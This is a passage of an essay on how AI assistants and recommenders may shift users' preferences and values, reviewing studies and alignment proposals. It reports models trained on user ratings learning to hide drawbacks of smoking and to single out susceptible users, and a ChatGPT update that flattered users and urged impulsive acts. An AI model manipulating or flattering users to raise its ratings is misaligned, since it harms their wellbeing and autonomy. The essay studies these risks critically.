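A short horizon would protect the writer, but not people in general. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses readers' trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. After an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it could still reward flattery if users come to like it.

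Another option is to score every week by the writer's preferences in the first week. A developer in effect does this by estimating a reward once and then training on it for a long time. Under this scoring, honest criticism beats praise by 60 points to 20 over ten weeks. But if the developer had collected her ratings after she came to like praise, the assistant would keep praising her even if she later tired of it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. This is value lock-in, and it results from fixing his preferences, which was meant to remove the incentive to influence him.

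### Do trained systems respond to the incentive?

Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms maximise clicks by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quoted the argument and called it bold and surprising. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested it on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period drove the users' tastes towards a single point. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, while users who saw random items kept more varied tastes.

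The researchers designed the simulated users so that their tastes would respond to what they saw. The simulation therefore shows that a recommender can exploit people whose tastes respond this way, but not how common such people are. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

A field experiment shows why changes in preferences are hard to measure. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign on a platform, meant to promote social good, changed what users engaged with. The recommender learned from their reactions, and users' feeds and engagement were still different after the campaign ended. Much of the lasting change seems to have been in the recommender, so a lasting change in what people click on doesn't prove that their preferences have changed.

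For language models, the most direct test is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The trained model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

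In another setting, a few users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour that already tempted them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from details of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The researchers admit that the feedback in the smoking example was unrealistic, and they tested no real people. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. When they tried training over as many as ten steps, the process became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to raise its score by influencing a user's next decision, but it does not show a model gradually changing someone's tastes over ten weeks, as in the example of the writer.

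The ChatGPT update shows that ratings from real users can also cause trouble. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this and other changes weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The episode shows that the company was rewarding the wrong thing, but it does not show that the model changed what users wanted, because flattery mostly exploits a preference people already have.

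Researchers disagree about how much of this tendency, known as sycophancy, comes from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure it at each stage of training in three open models. Before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy came from the text the models first learned from and the example answers that developers chose for them.

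Raters' preference for agreeable answers is also weaker than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

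But training can amplify a weak preference. In the model that Shapira and colleagues analyse, if all answers of one type earn the same reward, training multiplies the odds of one type over the other by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward and β is now the strength of the training. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons, which makes the gap ln(55/45), or 0.20. If a model agrees with false claims 30% of the time before training and β is 5, training raises that figure to 54%. If raters had no preference, it would stay at 30% at the same β.

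These findings are compatible. Ratings could have made sycophancy worse in ChatGPT, where the company had just added a reward based on users' reactions, even if they are not the main source of sycophancy in small open models. Removing ratings would not eliminate sycophancy, because models also adapt to users after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before her question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

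### The case for a fixed target

Treating preferences as fixed is a simplification, but it may be a good one, because values seem to change much more slowly than AI models are updated. Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the assumption in *Constructive Alignment*, but they distinguish values from short-term wants, practical goals and identity, and describe values as relatively persistent. Following Inglehart, they attribute changes in a society's values to younger generations replacing older ones. That takes decades, while OpenAI released five major updates to one model in about a year.

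The panel surveys of American adults also support the assumption that preferences are fixed. On most questions, the rate of lasting change was low enough that no more than about one person in a thousand would change her mind between model updates ten weeks apart. If developers collected new ratings for each update, the preferences they trained on would never be far out of date.

A fixed target is also easier to audit, because an auditor can check a model against a written rule but has little to check it against if the standard changes whenever users' preferences do. The users who tried the flattering version of ChatGPT before its release seemed to like it, so the update would have counted as a success if users' current approval had been the only standard. OpenAI could call it a failure because the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

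### Which preferences stay fixed

The history of earlier media only weakly supports the claim that core values are stable, because researchers seldom measured them. A larger problem is that alignment methods don't record core values. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, which is closer to an attitude or a passing want. A paid rater may also pick the answer she thinks a sensible person would approve of, so her choice partly reflects a perceived norm. The results also depend on how researchers ask. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues took from an open website where people vote for the response they prefer, but −2.3 points in a project that sampled people from five countries to study their values.

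The experiments on X's algorithm and the Mexican audio drama suggest that attitudes and perceived norms can change in much less time than a single model stays in use. Even if a person's core values stayed the same, training a system on her ratings could still reward it for influencing her.

Retraining would capture such changes but not their cause. In the writer's case, new ratings from week ten would show that she likes praise, and the next model would praise her more. Carroll and colleagues make this objection to retraining. Something similar happened on X, where the algorithm influenced which activists users began to follow, but a record of those follows would have made them look like the users' own choices.

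Models could influence people and then learn from them, and because developers mostly train one model on the ratings of many users, this could happen to a whole population at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies such feedback loops but notes that the influence need not be harmful or irreversible. If each model moved raters one percentage point towards its own typical responses, ten successive models would move them ten points, but an audit of any one model would find a change of only one point.

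The argument about auditing is sound, but it supports having written standards rather than treating preferences as fixed. A company can hold its model to a rule against flattery while accepting that users' tastes will change. A rule is not enough without tests, however, and OpenAI had a rule but no test for sycophancy in its release process. Standard tests can also miss manipulation, since some of the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained scored no worse than before on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

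The assumption that preferences are fixed is therefore safer for some uses than for others. A coding assistant rewarded for working code gains little by changing the user's preferences, because whether the code runs does not depend on them. An assistant that gives marriage advice and learns from the user's ratings could get much higher ratings by changing those preferences.

The assumption that preferences are fixed is least safe for children, the group in which earlier media and propaganda left the longest-lasting changes. The stability of adults' views is weak evidence about a child who starts talking to an assistant at eight. When she is old enough to rate its answers, developers will have no record of what she would have preferred without it.

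## Alignment proposals that expect AI to change human values

If an AI assistant has taught a writer to enjoy empty praise, a developer who wants to serve her preferences must choose between her old and new ones. Several groups of researchers accept that AI will change people like this. They disagree about whether to defer to one version of the person, look for standards outside her current preferences, or limit the change itself.

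### Which version of a person should judge?

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for scoring a system whose actions can change the person it serves. The writer's case shows how the rules differ. At first she rates a week of honest criticism 6 points and a week of praise 2. After three weeks of praise, she rates praise 9. Suppose she would then rate criticism only 3, that she would rate a week without comments 5 at either stage, and that her tastes would not have changed without the assistant.

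| Rule | Whose scores count | Best policy over ten weeks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers in each week, as she is then | Praise (69 points to 60) | Rewards changing her |
| Final | Hers at the end, applied to every week | Praise (90 to 60) | Rewards any influence she ends up endorsing |
| Initial | Hers at the start, applied to every week | Criticism (60 to 20) | Can lock in her first preferences |
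| Natural shifts | Those she would have given without the assistant | Criticism | Cannot help her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Hers in each week, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Criticism | Often permits very little |
| Myopic | Hers this week, ignoring the future | Criticism | Misses later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | One version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
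| Unambiguous desirability | All versions, each of which must like the result at least as much as having no assistant | No comments | Often permits only inaction |

Under unambiguous desirability, the assistant can't comment, because no mix of criticism and praise suits both the writer who likes criticism and the writer who likes praise. Each would rather have no comments than the kind the other likes.

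Four of the rules recommend honest criticism here, but they fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The natural-shifts rule would do the same, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone. The constrained rule would prevent a therapy chatbot from changing a patient's outlook, even though the patient may be using it for that purpose. These examples don't show how often each rule would fail.

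The final rule looks worst given the historical evidence. It would count Nazi indoctrination as a success for Germans who grew up under the Nazis and were still antisemitic some 60 years later, because they endorsed what they had learned. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

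The natural-shifts rule would avoid that mistake, but it requires knowing what each child would otherwise have believed. Even with thousands of respondents, researchers could estimate only the average difference between generations.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looked for a goal for advanced AI that did not depend on people's present wishes. According to the reference entry of the same name on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, the AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had developed further together. It would repeat this for humanity as a whole and find the desires that converge.

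In an example from an older LessWrong entry, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not help him. The case is easy because Fred has one aim and one false belief. Stigler and Becker would say that his tastes never changed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish such cases from genuine value change. A person's values may drift, or she may deliberately adopt a new way of life. In either case, her later values are no better informed than her earlier ones, so more knowledge does not settle which ones an AI should serve. They also think it is far from clear how to put extrapolated volition into practice.

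The historical record also gives little reason to expect convergence. National values have moved further apart in recent decades, even as people gained access to far more information. Ideal reflection might still bring them together, but surveys can't measure that. If people's desires did not converge, the AI would have few shared desires to act on.

### Standards that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit that it may not know what a user wants, leave hard choices to them, let their values grow without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They argue that current training already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not what would be best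 for their own lives.

This approach handles the writer's case well, because people could agree that a writing tutor should be honest about a bad chapter without first deciding which version of the pupil's values should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal does not require people to agree on everything. They suggest aligning AI with standards that people would accept if they negotiated, and letting users run their own assistants when the assistants have little effect on others. They hope for at least minimal safety rules where the dangers are greater.

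But an agreement reflects who took part. The French revolutionaries, for example, agreed on equal rights that left out women. An agreement also reflects what people think others will accept, which media can change. *New Dawn* made Rwandans more willing to admit mistrust in public, and the Mexican audio drama changed what people thought their neighbours took seriously. A widely used assistant could therefore influence the negotiations over its own standards.

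### Limits on how an assistant may change people

Kanwal and Tran say that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so alignment should govern that influence. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not keep her short-term wants in conflict with her deeper commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she should not wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
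- **Bounded influence:** it should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits compensate for one another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement alone would have the same flaw as the final rule, since a person may endorse whatever changes an assistant has made to her values, but bounded influence restricts how large those changes can be.

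The formula for bounded influence compares her expected preferences with the assistant and under some baseline, such as no assistant or a human tutor. If Δₜ is the distance between them at time t, the system must satisfy

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ≤ B and every Δₜ ≤ δ

where B and δ are the permitted maximums. Suppose that a maths assistant leaves a pupil 1 point keener on learning than the baseline after one month, 2 points after two and 3 points from then on. The total is 6 after three months and 33 after a year, although she has moved only 3 points. Any lasting change, however welcome, would eventually use up a fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she may be from the baseline at any one time, not how fast she gets there.

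It would also be hard to check whether a system had stayed within the limits for any one person. The short Schwartz questionnaire is so noisy that random error alone would typically change a person's score by about 0.9 standard deviations between two surveys. That is more than five times the effect of the Superman broadcasts on support for civil rights. Developers could still check average effects by randomly assigning large groups of users to different versions of an assistant.

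A limit on the amount of change also ignores its direction, so it would restrict a programme that reduced racism as much as one that increased it by the same amount. Inner coherence raises a similar problem, because the Great American Values Test worked by making viewers uncomfortable about a contradiction in their values. Whether the limit would permit such a programme depends on how much temporary conflict it allows, which Kanwal and Tran do not specify.

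### An assistant that remembers who its user was

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a danger that arises even if an assistant tries to serve its user faithfully. The assistant keeps a record of the user's values and acts on it. Because the record describes her past values, the assistant's influence pulls her back towards them.

In the simplest version, each value is a number. Let V be the user's value, M the assistant's record of it and E the value that would suit her circumstances best. At each step,

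change in V = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = r(V − M)

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how strongly she learns from her circumstances and r is how quickly the assistant updates its record.

If E moves at a steady speed v, then V and M eventually move at that speed too. For M to keep up, r(V − M) must equal v, so the record trails the user by v/r. The assistant therefore pulls her back by av/r at each step. Her learning has to overcome this pull and still move her forward by v, so w(E − V) = v + av/r. Her values trail her circumstances by

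E − V = (v/w)(1 + a/r)

This matches the paper's result. With the paper's default settings of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, the gap without an assistant is 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04.

| Assistant's pull (a) | Updating rate (r) | Gap between values and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.04 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.1 (default) | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The default assistant doubles the gap, and one that updates its record ten times more slowly makes the gap 11 times as large. Updating the record slowly therefore does more harm here than a strong pull.

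Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but in this version the user's values keep changing as fast as her circumstances do, with a longer lag. After a sudden change in circumstances, the equations imply that she would close half the gap between her values and her new circumstances in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with the default assistant and 80 with an assistant whose pull is 0.5.

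Values can slow down permanently if circumstances depend on them, for example because laws follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues add a term k for how quickly institutions move towards people's values. If outside forces alone would move circumstances at speed v, the whole society now moves at

v / [1 + (k/w)(1 + a/r)]

With k = 0.05, that is half of v without an assistant and a third of v with the default one.

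As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that pulls the user less strongly towards her past values, and updates its record of her values faster, when those values have fallen behind her circumstances. But this requires the assistant to identify which values would suit her circumstances, and the model assumes that adapting to circumstances is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a pull towards the past could protect people from a harmful shift, such as the erosion of human rights. In Germany in 1933, circumstances began to reward antisemitism. An assistant that held people to their earlier values might have done some good, but the proposed assistant would have weakened its pull towards those values as circumstances changed.

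A written standard can itself move users' values towards it. In another extension of the model, developers' fixed values also shape the assistant's record. Suppose two isolated groups would naturally settle at +1 and −1, and the developers' values are at 0. If the record moves towards the developers' values as readily as towards the user's, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 under the default settings, which halves the difference between them. Negotiated standards could have the same effect if they covered what users should value as well as how an assistant should behave.

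### When models learn from the people they influence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* examines a feedback loop that involves many users at once. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a policy is probably harmful. The developer trains the next model on conversations like hers, and that model's output describes the policy as harmful. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, although she is partly reading her own opinion again. The developer then trains another model on conversations that reflect her increased confidence.

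In the formal model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and the chatbot's answers. The chatbot gives weight p to each of the n users' beliefs, and each user gives weight q to the chatbot's belief. If npq is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false answer. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

That threshold looks worryingly low for a chatbot with a billion users, but people may trust a source less if they know it summarises a huge crowd. The model also leaves out conversations between users, and fact-checking could counteract the loop. The model concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies more directly to beliefs about a policy's effects than to how much someone values equality.

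The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was those people's own beliefs. On all four topics tested, the simulated people converged on a view near one end of the range. Language models may agree more readily than people do, so this shows only that the loop could work.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over about a year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, the corresponding effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

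The turning points are suggestive, but the researchers do not know what caused them. Messages to a chatbot are also weak evidence of people's values. If users began to ask mostly for help with essays on the same few political topics, their messages would become more alike even if their opinions did not.

### Do media freeze values or move them?

Most earlier media changed behaviour or attitudes rather than preserving them. Births fell faster in Brazil after Globo arrived, and X's algorithm made some users more conservative. But researchers usually looked for change, so they could easily have mistaken a medium that prevented it for one that had no effect. Western television may have prevented change in East Germany, where it seems to have made people more content with a regime they might otherwise have rejected.

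Broadcasters also sent everyone the same programme, whereas a personal assistant can reflect each user's own views. Social media feeds are a closer precedent, and they provide little evidence that seeing one's own views reflected strongly reinforces them. When researchers showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources for three months, the users' political attitudes did not detectably change. If those posts had been keeping people from changing their views, some change might have appeared, although the study may have been too short to detect it.

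The experiments on chatbots fit the models even less well. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that AI can influence people, including a study in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% for at least two months. But in that study, AI moved people away from their old views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar effect.

The default pull of 0.1 is also strong. At every step it closes a tenth of the gap between the user and the record, and it is twice as strong as her own learning. If a step were a week and nothing else influenced her or the record, the pull would close 57% of the gap in eight weeks. By comparison, eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income moved support by one percentage point. That experiment pushed people towards a new view instead of an old one, so it doesn't measure the same pull, but nothing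 in the evidence so far suggests a pull as strong as 0.1 a week. The model does not specify how long a step is, and the comparison would change if steps were much shorter or longer than a week.

It also leaves out births and deaths. Even if an assistant froze every adult's values, a society's average would still change as younger generations replaced older ones. To freeze a society's values, assistants would also have to pass older users' values on to children, which could happen if developers trained children's assistants mainly on what adults had said and approved.

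### Who may decide which changes are legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe welcome and unwelcome influence, so the model alone cannot identify which changes are legitimate, meaning acceptable to bring about in another person. Suppose a child gives piano practice 2 points at first and 9 after some weeks of encouragement. The writer's scores for praise were the same, but many people who would object to the flattery would approve of the piano lessons. Kanwal and Tran also admit that someone has to judge which changes are improvements. They note that leaving people alone is a poor standard where addiction or discrimination has already shaped people's wants.

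People may agree more easily on acceptable methods of changing values than on acceptable results. Those who disagree about basic income could agree that a chatbot should tell the truth, disclose its aim and let the user stop. Nazi schooling fails these conditions, whatever its pupils later thought of it. The Great American Values Test meets them only in part, since its presenters used real survey results but its viewers did not know they were in an experiment.

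Rules about methods would not prevent large changes. One open conversation about basic income changed opinions far more than eight weeks of hidden argument. A user can at least argue back in an open conversation, although people argue back less when they know they are talking to an AI.

For adults, the most defensible approach is to let users decide how their own values should develop, and to let the people affected set the rules on which methods AI may use. Developers should not set those rules alone, because they may profit from changes in users' values and their choices reach millions of people at once. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, this would take political institutions as well as better algorithms.

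Children cannot make that choice for themselves in the same way. Their early preferences are a poor guide to what they will care about later, and if they come to approve of the influence, that may be because it shaped their values. Parents and schools already make such decisions for them, within limits set by law. The producers of the Superman serial also made one for millions of young Americans when they chose to promote tolerance. People who are glad of that decision might still not want an AI company to have the same power.
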